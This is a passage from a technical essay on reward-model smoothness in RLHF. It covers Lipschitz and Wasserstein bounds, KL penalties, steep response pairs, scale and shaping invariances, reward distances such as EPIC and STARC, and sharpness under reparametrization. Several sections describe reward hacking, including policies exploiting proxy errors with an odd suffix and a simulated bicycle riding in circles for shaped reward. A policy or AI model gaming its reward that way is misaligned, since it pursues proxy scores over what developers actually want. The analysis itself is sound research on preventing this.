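4. Use the upper end of a confidence interval for the distribution's upper limit.

The stated confidence holds only in the limit of infinitely many pairs. The method also needs new samples of the true function, which must be deterministic because two different outcomes for the same input would imply an infinite slope. Annotators often disagree about the same responses, so a reward model's developer would need to average many judgments before using the method. Even then, the estimate would cover only the region the developer sampled, and optimization may take the policy outside it.

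### From single responses to whole policies

A policy produces many responses, so developers care about the reward function's average error over them. Extending the bound to averages requires a distance between policies, and the Wasserstein distance $W_1$ suits this. Each policy spreads probability over the space of responses, and $W_1$ is the smallest total movement that turns one policy's distribution into the other's, counting the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. For example, if the smallest such movement shifts a tenth of the probability by 5 units, the distance is 0.5.

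The cheapest way of moving the earth matches responses from the old policy $\pi_0$ with responses from the new policy $\pi$. Within each matched pair, the error changes by at most $L_e$ times the distance between the two responses. Averaging over the pairs gives

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e]\big| \le L_e \, W_1(\pi, \pi_0)$$

With $L_e = 4$ and a Wasserstein distance of 0.5, the average error can change by at most 2 points.

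No better bound is possible from this information. By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, which *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (2025) applies to language model alignment, $W_1$ is the largest possible difference between a function's averages under the two distributions when the function has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The GAN critics described earlier are trained to approximate such a function. So for any two policies, some error function with constant $L_e$ comes arbitrarily close to the bound.

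*Dual-Frontier* (2026) derives a similar bound for agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, and calls the smoothness assumption "indispensable". Without it, the model could predict a state that is very close to the real one but has a very different value.

Developers usually limit KL divergence instead. Wahi shows that if the error always lies within a range of width $M$, its average changes by at most $M\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. This bound requires no smoothness and no distance between responses, but it is weak. The average can never change by more than $M$, so the bound adds no information once the KL divergence reaches 2 nats. Best-of-16 sampling already reaches about 1.8 nats, where the bound is $0.95M$.

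KL divergence may offer no protection if errors are effectively unbounded. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies rewards with heavy tails, where extreme values are much less rare than under a normal distribution. It proves that some policies can then gain arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the original policy, while doing no better than that policy on the true reward.

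Suppose the original policy gives a certain response one time in a billion, and the proxy overrates it by 1,000 points. A new policy that gives this response 1% of the time raises the average error by about 10 points, but its KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.15 nats. If $L_e$ were 4, a response with an error that large would have to be at least about 250 units from any accurately scored response. Moving 1% of the probability that far makes the Wasserstein distance at least about 2.5, so a Wasserstein penalty would reflect the change.

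Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and neither clearly showed heavy tails. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, would score highly. A policy that produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise its average score by only about 0.02 points.

All these bounds limit only the maximum error, so a policy that moves further from the original can have less error. In Wahi's example, the original policy gives three outputs equal probability. All three have a true reward of 0, but the proxy gives the second a score of 1. Changing the probabilities to 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 produces a KL divergence of 0.28 nats and reduces the average error from 0.33 to 0.15. A smaller shift, of 0.013 nats, raises the average error to 0.4 because it makes the second output more likely.

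### Penalizing the Wasserstein distance

The bound for policies has two factors, $L_e$ and $W_1$. Smoothing the reward model is an attempt to control $L_e$, but a developer could also control $W_1$ by penalizing it in place of KL divergence. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) does something close to this. In its motivating example, the reference policy answers "cat" to a question about a picture of a small cat. A policy that answers "kitten" is much closer in meaning than one that answers "table". KL divergence is infinite in both cases if the answers don't overlap with the reference policy's, whereas a Wasserstein distance can take the similarity of the words into account.

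Na and colleagues' penalty doesn't quite limit the $W_1$ in the bound. It compares the two policies' next-token probabilities and sums the results over the response, with an entropy term added to speed up the calculation. Replacing "is" with "isn't" early in an answer might add little to the penalty at that position but reverse the meaning of the whole answer. A small penalty therefore guarantees a small change in error only if the amount assigned to each token substitution reflects how much it can matter. Na and colleagues justify the method by saying that it respects meaning, and they report better results than with KL penalties.

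The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups this method with trust-region methods, which limit how far an update can move a policy. Most of these methods measure movement from the policy's previous version, while Na and colleagues measure it from a fixed reference policy. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) uses a Wasserstein distance between distributions over reward functions, which describes how wrong the reward model might be rather than how far the policy has moved.

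### From a flat policy to an accurate reward

Ackermann and colleagues try to connect policy flatness, which developers can influence during training, to the reward model's accuracy on the policy's current responses. They do this in two steps, both about steep pairs, which are pairs of responses within a distance $\delta$ of each other whose proxy scores differ by more than $K$.

Their Proposition 3.3 shows that steep pairs are rare at a flat maximum. It assumes that:

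- responses are points in a continuous space, and the policy generates each one by adding Gaussian noise $Z$, with a fixed covariance, to a mean that depends on the policy's weights;
- small changes to the weights can move this mean in any direction (its Jacobian matrix has full row rank);
- the proxy is $\beta$-smooth, so its slope changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance;
- no change to the weights of length up to $\mathcal{E}$ lowers the expected proxy reward by more than $\hat{L}$.

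Because the weights control the mean, flatness in the weights implies that the expected reward is also nearly flat when the mean moves by up to some distance $D$. A $\beta$-smooth function cannot be very steep at the centre of such a region. After an allowance for the noise, its slope there is at most

$$G = \frac{\hat{L}}{D} + \frac{\beta D}{2} + \beta\, \mathbb{E}\|Z\|$$

Away from the centre, the slope can grow by only $\beta$ per unit. It therefore stays at or below $K/\delta$ within a radius of $\rho_0 = (K/\delta - G)/\beta$, provided that $K/\delta$ is greater than $G$. A steep pair needs at least one response outside this radius, so

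$$P(\text{steep pair}) \le 2\,P(\|Z\| > \rho_0)$$

Suppose responses are single numbers, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and $\beta = 4$, $D = 0.2$, $\delta = 1$ and $K = 2$. With $\hat{L} = 0.1$, the slope limit $G$ is 1.22, the radius is 0.195, and at most about 10% of pairs are steep. If the maximum is five times flatter, with $\hat{L} = 0.02$, at most about 0.6% of pairs are steep.

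The result weakens quickly in higher dimensions. If responses have 1,000 coordinates with the same noise in each, the average length of $Z$ is about 3.2 and the noise term alone contributes 12.6 to $G$. That exceeds $K/\delta = 2$, so the proposition no longer applies. The paper also bounds $D$ only from above, but a guarantee needs a lower bound. The full-rank assumption supplies one for small changes, but that bound depends on the direction in which the weights move the mean least, and could be tiny.

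Assuming that the proxy is $\beta$-smooth also rules out the narrowest spikes. With $\beta = 4$, a five-point rise from a point of zero slope to a smooth peak must span at least 2.2 units. The two-weight ReLU network from the previous section is not $\beta$-smooth for any $\beta$, since its slope jumps from 0 to 6 at $x=0$.

Proposition 3.4 connects steep pairs to the Bradley-Terry loss. It doesn't need a Gaussian policy or a $\beta$-smooth proxy. It assumes instead that annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry model with the true reward, that the true reward has Lipschitz constant $L_2$, and that $K > L_2\delta$. The excess loss, meaning the proxy's loss minus the loss that the true reward itself would have, then satisfies

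$$\text{excess loss} \ge 2\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L_2\delta)\big)^2\, P(\text{steep pair})$$

Take $K = 2$ and $L_2\delta = 0.5$. For a steep pair, the proxy predicts that annotators will prefer the option it scores higher with probability at least 0.88. The true rewards differ by at most 0.5, so the real probability is at most 0.62. The prediction is therefore off by at least 0.258. By a standard inequality, the excess loss on a steep pair is at least twice the square of this error, or 0.133. If 10% of the policy's pairs are steep, the average excess loss over all its pairs is at least 0.013.

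That is small compared with the loss of 0.69 from guessing at random, partly because the inequality is loose. When $L_2\delta = 0.5$, the inequality gives at most 0.285 per steep pair, but if the proxy separated the two responses by 20 points, the actual excess loss on that pair would be at least 6.9.

### Steepness can prove an error but not accuracy

The two propositions together don't prove that flat policies have accurate rewards. Flatness sets an upper bound on the share of steep pairs, and steep pairs set a lower bound on the excess loss. Removing the steep pairs reduces that lower bound to zero, but the loss can still be far above zero.

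If the true reward is known to be less steep than the learned reward, the learned reward must be wrong somewhere. For example, if the learned reward function scores two responses 2 points apart and their true rewards differ by at most 0.5, its errors on the two responses differ by at least 1.5. At least one score is therefore off by 0.75 or more, and adding a constant to all the scores can't change that. Showing such an error requires an actual pair of responses. A large upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, such as the product of a network's layer norms, isn't enough, because the network may be much smoother than the bound.

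A constant reward is the simplest proof that a smooth reward function can be inaccurate. It gives every response the same score, so its Lipschitz constant is zero and every policy has the same expected reward. But it has a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.69 on every comparison and doesn't separate good responses from terrible ones. The reversed reward $-r^*$ is worse. A constant reward doesn't push the policy in any direction, while $-r^*$ is exactly as smooth as the true reward $r^*$ and pushes the policy towards the worst responses available.

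Research on imitation learning makes a similar distinction between stability and accuracy. In *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) limit the Lipschitz constant of a policy that copies an expert, which bounds how much small errors in the policy's observations can reduce its performance. The bound is relative to the same policy's performance with perfect observations. A comparison with the expert must also include the policy's copying error, and they warn that a hard limit on the Lipschitz constant can increase that error.

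Steep pairs can also become rare because reward hacking has succeeded. Suppose the proxy overrates responses with an odd suffix, and the policy adds it with probability $p$. The chance that exactly one of two sampled responses has the suffix is $2p(1-p)$, which is 50% at $p = 0.5$, 2% at $p = 0.99$ and 0.02% at $p = 0.9999$. Once nearly every response has the suffix, few pairs show the jump in reward, and the loss on the policy's own pairs need not be high. Ackermann and colleagues say that their theory covers only errors from overly sharp maxima.

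### Is the true reward smooth?

Everything above depends on the true reward having a modest Lipschitz constant, which is doubtful for text under the most obvious measures of distance. If adding the single word "not" to the earlier sentence about mushrooms changes the true reward by 8 points, $L_2$ is at least 8 per word. If the proxy's constant is also 8, the nearest-point bound allows an error of 160 points for a response ten words away from the training data.

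The same problem arises in mathematics. A strict grader would give the correct answer "17 × 24 = 408" a 1 and the incorrect answer "17 × 24 = 409" a 0. If a developer limited the reward model to a change of 0.1 per character, its scores for the two answers could differ by at most 0.1, so at least one would be wrong by 0.45 or more. "The product is four hundred and eight" also deserves a 1, though it shares hardly any characters with the first answer. A good reward model therefore has to be steep in some places and flat in others, and a single limit on the slope cannot specify where.

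Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes continuous responses, while language models produce discrete tokens, and they tested the method on language models partly for that reason. They also concede that in reasoning tasks, one could argue that only a single answer in a specific format deserves any reward, which would violate the continuity assumption. In response they suggest, as mentioned earlier, that distance should be semantic and could be measured in the language model's hidden states.

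This reply works well for the mushroom example, where the two sentences mean opposite things. A good semantic distance would put them far apart, so the true reward could change a lot between them without being steep. The same distance would put two wrong answers that differ only in their brackets close together, so a large difference in their scores would rightly count as evidence of an error.

The assumption that the true reward is smooth is less convincing for a long proof with one wrong digit. The flawed proof has the same subject, method and conclusion as the correct one, and by most ordinary standards the two are very similar in meaning. A developer could define distance so that they are far apart. In the extreme case, the distance between two responses is the difference in their true rewards. The assumption is then empty, because the true reward always has a Lipschitz constant of 1,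 and nobody can compute the distance without already knowing the true reward.

Using the language model's own hidden states avoids this circularity, but developers often build the reward model from the same language model, so the two may share blind spots. If neither network represents the difference between a valid proof and an invalid one, their hidden states for the two proofs will be close together and the proofs will get almost the same score. The reward will look smooth there even though one of the scores is badly wrong.

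## Can the Lipschitz constant change while the preferences stay the same?

The Lipschitz constant can change by any factor while the preferences stay the same. It depends on the units of score and distance, and a language reward model has no natural unit for either. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies the constant by 100 but leaves every response in the same order. Before comparing two reward models by their smoothness, a developer needs to know which differences in the constant are meaningful.

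### The scale of the scores

Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy weights each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\tau$ is the KL coefficient. Multiplying both by the same positive number leaves the optimal policy unchanged. For example, a reward with a Lipschitz constant of 2, used with $\tau = 0.1$, gives the same optimal policy as the same reward multiplied by 100, which has a constant of 200, used with $\tau = 10$.

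The ratio of the Lipschitz constant $L$ to the KL coefficient $\tau$ is meaningful. If two responses to a prompt are a distance $d$ apart, optimization can change their relative odds by a factor of at most $e^{Ld/\tau}$. Readers who are given $L$ without $\tau$ can therefore tell little about how strongly the policy can favour a spike in the reward.

A change of scale can also easily look like a benefit of smoothness. Suppose a developer adds spectral normalization, every score shrinks tenfold, and the developer doesn't change $\tau$. The optimal policy is then the same as if the developer had kept the old scores and raised $\tau$ tenfold. It stays closer to the reference policy than before and probably overoptimizes less, even though the reward model ranks every pair the same way. To show that smoothness helped, the developer would have to retune $\tau$ or compare policies at equal KL divergence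 from the reference policy.

Best-of-$n$ sampling depends only on which response scores highest, and that response stays the same if $r$ is replaced by $r^3$, $e^r$ or any other increasing function of $r$. For example, $e^r$ turns scores of 1, 2 and 10 into 2.7, 7.4 and about 22,000. The new reward is far steeper at the top, but the third response still scores highest. Dividing every score by a million would make the reward look extremely smooth, and the same response would still be selected.

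### How far comparisons fix the scale

Training on comparisons does give the scores a scale. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 73% preference for one response over another corresponds to a score difference of 1 point, and an 88% preference to 2 points. A model that scored either pair 10 points apart would predict a 99.995% preference, and its loss would be large on the comparisons where annotators chose the other response.

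*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what different kinds of data can determine about a reward function. With unlimited comparisons from annotators who err exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the data determine the size of the differences in reward. With annotators who never err, the data determine only the order of the rewards, and the reward function multiplied by any positive number fits equally well. Noisy annotators therefore reveal more about the reward than perfect ones. The researchers stress that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

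The scale therefore partly measures how consistent the annotators are. Suppose two groups have the same preferences, but careful annotators choose the better response 88% of the time and hurried ones only 73%. Between the same two responses, the reward model trained on the hurried group's choices will have half the difference in reward, and so half the slope, which means it will look smoother because its data were noisier.

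Real datasets usually contain one judgment per pair, which further weakens the link between preferences and the scale of the scores. Once a reward model ranks all its training pairs correctly, doubling every score always lowers the loss. For a correctly ranked pair whose scores differ by one point, the loss is 0.31. It drops to 0.13 if the difference doubles and to 0.00005 if it grows tenfold. No finite scale is best, so the scores keep growing until the developer stops training or a penalty on the weights limits them.

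Ranking errors stop this growth. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained a reward model for one pass over the data and reached about 70% accuracy on held-out comparisons. If a model with that accuracy gave every pair the same difference in score, its held-out loss would be lowest at a difference of 0.85 points. On pairs it had memorized, the loss would keep falling as the difference grew. Two reward models with identical rankings can therefore have very different Lipschitz constants only because one trained for longer.

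### Terms that change the slope but not the best policy

A developer can also add certain terms to a reward without changing the preferences it represents. The simplest is an offset $f(x)$ that depends only on the prompt $x$. It cancels from the Bradley-Terry probabilities because annotators compare responses to the same prompt. It also cancels from the optimal policy because it multiplies the weight of every response to that prompt by the same factor, $e^{f(x)/\tau}$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues prove both facts in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) and treat rewards that differ by such an offset as equivalent.

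The offset can be arbitrarily steep. Suppose it adds 50 points to every response whenever the prompt ends with a question mark. "Is this safe" and "Is this safe?" differ by one character, so the reward now changes by about 50 points per character, but this gives no policy an advantage. Measuring the slope only between responses to the same prompt removes the offset's effect.

Tasks with many steps, such as controlling a robot, allow a larger family of changes called potential-based shaping. The designer picks any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and replaces the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ with

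$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much the agent values later rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping preserves the optimal policy. They also proved that any other added term can change it in some environment.

An example in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), shows why the subtraction matters. A cyclist moves along a row of four positions, losing 1 point per move, and earns 100 points for reaching the goal from the last one. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move forward. Going forward and back now earns $2 - 1 = 1$ point, so the cyclist does best by going back and forth forever. (This happened in a 1998 experiment with a simulated bicycle, which learned to ride in circles.) A potential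 that rises by 3 per position also adds 3 points for each move forward, but it subtracts 3 for each move back. The cyclist then loses 2 points per round trip, as in the original problem, and heading for the goal is best again.

If the potential in the same example rises by 3,000 per position, a move forward earns 2,999 points and a move back loses 3,001, but the round trip still loses 2. The reward is now about a thousand times steeper, and the best route is the same.

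Shaping can still affect how an agent learns. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that for several common algorithms, shaping has the same effect on every update as changing the agent's initial estimates of each action's value. A badly chosen potential therefore gives the agent a bad starting point, and with limited training it may never reach the optimal policy.

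Shaping is less of a problem for a reward model that scores only finished responses. If the potential of a finished response is zero, as the theory requires for tasks that end, shaping only subtracts $\Phi(x)$, an offset that depends only on the prompt. Shaping is not limited in this way when a reward model scores each token or reasoning step, or when a discriminator scores each action of a robot.

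Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, use this freedom to search for the potential that makes a reward function smoothest, meaning that rewards for consecutive steps differ as little as possible. In one test, they took a ten-by-ten grid with a single rewarding square and disguised the reward with random shaping. The search still recovered something close to the original.

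Rewards learned from comparisons or demonstrations remained noisy after the same treatment. Jenner and Gleave conclude that shaping could not explain the noise, and in a second environment they judge that it probably reflects real errors in the learned reward. The roughness of the smoothest equivalent reward therefore seems more informative than the roughness of the reward that training produced. But a correct reward can also be rough, so this roughness isn't a pure measure of error. The original grid reward, for example, jumps from 0 to 1 at the goal.

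### Distances between reward functions

Other researchers compare a learned reward with the true one, using distances that remove such changes first. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It replaces each reward $R$ with a standard version,

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

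where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are random states and actions. If shaping raises $\Phi(s)$, the first term falls and the average of $-R(s,A,S')$ rises by the same amount, so the potential cancels. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard versions and reports $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. Correlation is unaffected by scale, so a reward and a copy 100 times larger are at distance 0 despite the hundredfold difference in their Lipschitz constants. A reward and its negative have the same Lipschitz constant but are at distance 1, the largest possible.

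*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) also removes changes that redistribute reward among the possible next states without changing the average. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability and earns 1 point in both. Changing the rewards to 1,001 and −999 leaves the average at 1, so every policy's expected reward stays the same. Two reward functions rank all policies identically in a given environment exactly when they differ only by this kind of redistribution, potential-based shaping and positive scaling. STARC distances remove all three differences before comparing reward functions. The paper proves that these distances give upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss of true reward from optimizing the wrong reward function, and that EPIC gives neither under the paper's definition of that loss.

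Redistribution is harmless only while the environment stays the same. If the probabilities in the example became 60% and 40%, the action would earn 201 points on average instead of 1. So the two versions aren't equivalent for a developer who plans to use the reward in a new environment.

Unlike the Lipschitz constant, EPIC and STARC distances require a second reward function. But their first step, canonicalization, could also be applied before measuring slope, and one of Gleave and colleagues' theorems shows why it should be. In continuous environments, two rewards can agree on almost every sampled transition and still differ greatly on the few that an optimal policy visits. The theorem rules this out by assuming that both rewards have Lipschitz constant $L$, and its bound on the lost reward includes a term proportional to $L$ times the size of the reward.

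The theorem states $L$ for the original rewards, but the proof applies it to the standardized ones, and only the proof's version makes sense. Multiplying both rewards by 0.001 makes the lost reward 1,000 times smaller. If $L$ referred to the original rewards, the Lipschitz term would become a million times smaller, and the developer could make it negligible just by changing units.

### The units of the input

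A developer can rescale the distances between inputs, as well as the scores, without changing the preferences. Let $e$ be a token's embedding and $W$ the weight matrix that the next layer applies to it. Suppose the developer multiplies every embedding by 10 and divides $W$ by 10. Since $(W/10)(10e) = We$, the rest of the network receives the same numbers and every text keeps its score.

The measured slope nevertheless falls tenfold. Suppose two responses differ in one word, the embeddings of the two words are 0.2 apart, and the scores differ by 1 point. The ratio is 5 points per unit. After the change, the embeddings are 2 apart and the ratio is 0.5. Some designs include such a factor from the start. The original 2017 transformer multiplied each embedding by the square root of its number of coordinates, or about 22.6 for 512 coordinates. The slope measured with respect to the embeddings before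 this multiplication is larger by that factor than the slope measured after it.

Spectral normalization of the layers after the embeddings doesn't stop the Lipschitz constant from changing while the preferences stay the same. For example, suppose a ReLU network without bias terms has three such layers, with largest singular values of 2, 3 and 5. Normalizing them divides every score by 30. If training then makes every embedding 30 times larger, the scores return to what they were. The network now satisfies a Lipschitz bound of 1 with respect to its embeddings, but it still has all its original errors, including any spike that a policy could exploit.

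The constraint is effective only if something else limits the size of the embeddings. The developer could freeze them or cap their length. A small learning rate might also keep them from growing thirtyfold, but that would depend on how long training lasts.

Most transformers also contain normalization layers, which rescale each vector to a standard size. If one comes directly after the embeddings, multiplying the embeddings by 10 leaves the scores unchanged without any change to $W$, but the measured slope still falls tenfold. The workaround from the previous example then fails, because larger embeddings no longer produce larger scores. However, normalization layers usually include a trainable multiplier that can enlarge the scores instead. Short vectors provide another workaround, because the layer is very steep for them. A small sideways movement turns a vector of length 0.1 ten times as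 far as it turns a vector of length 1.

Residual connections add each layer's output to its input, so if only the embeddings grow tenfold, the layers' contributions become relatively small and the scores change. To preserve the scores, the developer must also multiply each layer's output by 10. The running total then grows by the same factor throughout, and the final normalization layer removes it. Spectral normalization of the output matrices prevents this adjustment, so it does restrict a typical transformer. But it limits how much the layers can change the embeddings, which is different from how much a small change of wording can change the score.

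Robot states are different because they are measured in physical units, which training cannot change. If a reward changes by 2 points per metre of gripper position, it changes by 0.02 points per centimetre. An engineer who knows that the camera locates the gripper to within a centimetre can also say how much the reward should be allowed to change over that distance.

Even for robots, the distance between states is partly arbitrary. A state usually combines positions, angles and speeds, and someone must decide how many radians count as much as a metre. Training code often settles this by dividing each measurement by its standard deviation in the data. If a joint hardly moved in the demonstrations, with a standard deviation of 0.01 radians, a change in its angle then counts 100 times as much as it would in raw radians.

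### Choosing better units

A defender of smoothness can reply that these examples only show the raw constant is a poor measure. Dividing it by the spread of the rewards, such as the standard deviation of scores across responses to the same prompt, gives a slope in standard deviations per unit of distance. A reward with a constant of 6 and a standard deviation of 2 has a normalized constant of 3. Multiplying the reward by ten raises those values to 60 and 20, so the normalized constant is still 3.

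The preference margin $m$, the difference in score between the preferred and the rejected response, is an alternative with a clear interpretation. Reversing the ranking by altering one response requires moving that response a distance of at least $m/L$. With $m = 1.5$ and $L = 6$, that distance is 0.25. Rescaling the scores doesn't change it, because $m$ and $L$ are multiplied by the same factor.

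Peter Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky removed the scale in much the same way in their 2017 spectrally normalized margin bounds for classifiers. Their limit on test error grows with the product of the layers' largest singular values, times a correction factor, divided by the margin on the training examples. But the bound applies to new examples from the same source as the training data, and a policy under optimization moves away from that source.

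Normalizing the output deals with only some of the changes:

| Change | What stays the same | Lipschitz constant | Constant divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and KL coefficient × 10 | KL-regularized optimum | × 10 | same |
| Prompt-only offset | optimum and best-of-$n$ choice | can grow without limit | same, if measured within each prompt |
| Potential-based shaping | optimal policy | can grow without limit | can change |
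| Any increasing function of the reward | best-of-$n$ choice | can change by any factor | can change |
| Embeddings × 10, next layer ÷ 10 | every score | ÷ 10 | ÷ 10 |

To deal with the last row, a developer can choose a measure of distance before training and keep it unchanged, for example by using a separate, frozen text encoder. *AMPO* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2025) measures distances between responses with such an encoder, though to choose training examples rather than to test a reward model. Ackermann and colleagues suggest using hidden states, but these change as the language model trains, so the measured slope of a frozen reward model could rise or fall while all its scores stayed the same. Taking the hidden states from a frozen copy of the language model would avoid this.

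Another way is to fix a set of edits, such as swapping a word for a synonym or adding a blank line, and record the largest change in score from any single edit. The result, in standard deviations per edit, doesn't depend on embeddings, so rescaling inside the network can't affect it. Some benchmarks for reward models use edits similarly.

The developer still chooses the encoder or edits, as well as the responses used to compute the spread. Gupta and colleagues allow any sentence or document encoder. If the encoder ignores formatting, two answers that differ only in their bullet points get nearly identical embeddings, so even a small gap in their scores looks steep. The same gap looks gentle if the encoder tracks formatting. For the spread, suppose scores normally have a standard deviation of 1, and the developer adds 1% of garbage responses that all score 50 points below average. The standard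 deviation rises to about 5, and the reward looks about five times smoother.

Conventions could settle all this well enough to compare reward models within one project. Showing that a particular threshold, such as 3 standard deviations per unit, is safe would still require evidence that reward models below it remain more reliable under optimization.

### Why the shape of the scores still matters

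Changing a reward function may greatly affect reinforcement learning even if the order of all responses stays the same. Fu and colleagues tested this with Preference As Reward (PAR). For each prompt, PAR subtracts the score of a reference response from the score of the policy's response and applies the logistic function to the difference, so rewards lie between 0 and 1. With a single reference response, this preserves the order of responses to a prompt, so best-of-$n$ sampling would choose the same response as before.

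The logistic function has a slope of at most 1/4, so PAR reduces the Lipschitz constant for responses to the same prompt at least fourfold. It shrinks differences between high scores much more. Raising a response's score from 0 to 5 points above the reference adds 0.49 to its reward, while raising it from 5 to 10 adds only 0.007. The policy therefore earns little extra reward for reaching the very high scores that errors often produce.

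Fu and colleagues trained a language model with 2 billion parameters by PPO. Another language model then judged how often its answers beat those of the starting model, with a correction for length. Several methods that they compared with PAR also change the scale or range of the rewards:

| Treatment of the reward | Win rate after one pass | Win rate at best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 70.5% |
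| Subtract running mean, divide by running standard deviation | 0.03% | 69.9% |
| Clip to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Penalize large scores while training the reward model | 0.0% | 69.4% |
| Rescale to between running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

The policy collapsed without treatment but not with PAR. However, the best checkpoints were about equally good, so PAR didn't make the reward model any better at distinguishing good answers from bad ones. Its practical benefit comes from gentler optimization, which kept the policy good for longer and so gives developers more time to stop training.

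Two of the treatments only subtract one number and divide by another, but only one of the two runs collapsed. Scale probably explains part of the difference. Dividing by the full range leaves much smaller rewards than dividing by the standard deviation, so the same KL coefficient restrains the policy more. In the same experiments, raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate. Clipping failed too, which suggests that bounding the rewards is not enough if the bounds can move, since the permitted range rises with the average score.

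Subtracting the reference score also matters, even though the score is the same for every response to a given prompt. The logistic function performed much worse without it. Such an offset has no effect on a plain reward, but when a nonlinear function is applied afterward, the offset determines which responses fall on the steep part of the curve.

These results depend on the training algorithm. PPO uses a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and Fu and colleagues argue that very large rewards make its predictions unstable. They saw no reward hacking with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. For each prompt, GRPO takes the rewards for a group of responses, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying all the rewards by 100 has no effect. Ackermann and colleagues use a variant of GRPO without the division, in which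 the same change would make the reward 100 times stronger relative to any penalty.

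## Can sharpness change while the function stays the same?

Two reward models can give every response the same score and differ greatly in sharpness. Sharpness depends on what happens when the weights change, and many different settings of the weights compute the same function. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed how to move between such settings to make a network look arbitrarily sharp. They studied loss sharpness in ordinary prediction tasks, but the same method changes output sharpness and policy flatness.

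### Moving scale between layers

The argument relies only on the fact that multiplying a relu's input by a positive number $c$ multiplies its output by $c$. If a developer multiplies one layer's weights by $c$ and divides the next layer's weights by $c$, the two changes cancel for every input.

The two-weight network from earlier, $r(x) = w_2\,\mathrm{relu}(w_1 x)$, had weights of 2 and 3. With $c = 10$ they become 20 and 0.3. The score is still $6x$ for positive $x$, and the slope and the product of the layer norms are both still 6. But the parameter gradient at $x = 1$ changes from $(3, 2)$ to $(0.3, 20)$, and its length rises from about 3.6 to about 20. A weight perturbation of length 0.1 can now move the score by about 2 points instead of about 0.36.

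Here are four versions of the same function. Loss sharpness is measured using perturbations of length 0.1 and a single comparison, in which the annotator preferred $x=1$ to $x=0$.

| Weights | Input slope | Product of layer norms | Parameter gradient at $x=1$ | Loss sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.45 and 2.45 | 6 | 6 | 3.46 | 0.001 |
| 2 and 3 | 6 | 6 | 3.6 | 0.001 |
| 20 and 0.3 | 6 | 6 | 20 | 0.016 |
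| 60 and 0.1 | 6 | 6 | 60 | 0.69 |

With weights of 60 and 0.1, a perturbation of length 0.1 can set the second weight to zero. Every response then scores 0, and the loss rises to 0.69, the same as guessing. Dinh and colleagues' general proof extends this to any perturbation length. They shrink one layer until a perturbation of that length can set its weights to zero, and enlarge the other layer so that the function stays the same.

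They prove similar results for curvature, which many researchers use to measure sharpness. If the loss has any curvature at a minimum, rescaling can make the largest curvature there exceed any chosen value. In a deeper network, rescaling can do this in many directions at once. If the smallest layer has 1,000 weights, rescaling can make all but at most 1,000 of the nonzero curvatures as large as desired.

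Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an older definition in 1997, which fails for a different reason. It measures flatness by the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays roughly constant. In the two-weight network, the score at $x = 1$ stays between 5.9 and 6.1 wherever $w_1 w_2$ does. That region is an infinitely long strip with infinite area. Dinh and colleagues show that the volume is infinite for every nontrivial minimum of a network with one hidden layer, so all of these minima are equally flat by this definition.

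It follows that if one network generalizes better than another, some network computes the same function as the better one but is sharper than the worse one. Dinh and colleagues accept that flatter minima found by ordinary training have tended to generalize better. They also could not find a similar flaw in a version of sharpness that perturbs the weights only within a random subspace. They conclude that a sharpness value means little without a specified parametrization.

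### Is the objection as damaging to a penalty as to a measurement?

Rescaling can make the two-weight network look arbitrarily sharp, but hardly any flatter. At $x=1$, the two components of the parameter gradient are $w_2$ and $w_1$, and their product is always 6. The gradient is shortest when both equal $\sqrt 6$ (about 2.45), which gives a length of $\sqrt{12}$ (about 3.46). The original weights already gave a length within 5% of this minimum.

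The objection therefore seriously undermines sharpness as a measurement. Another network, with weights of 10 and 0.3, has a slope of only 3. Its parameter gradient at $x=1$ has length of about 10, so it looks nearly three times as sharp as the original network, even though the original's slope is twice as large.

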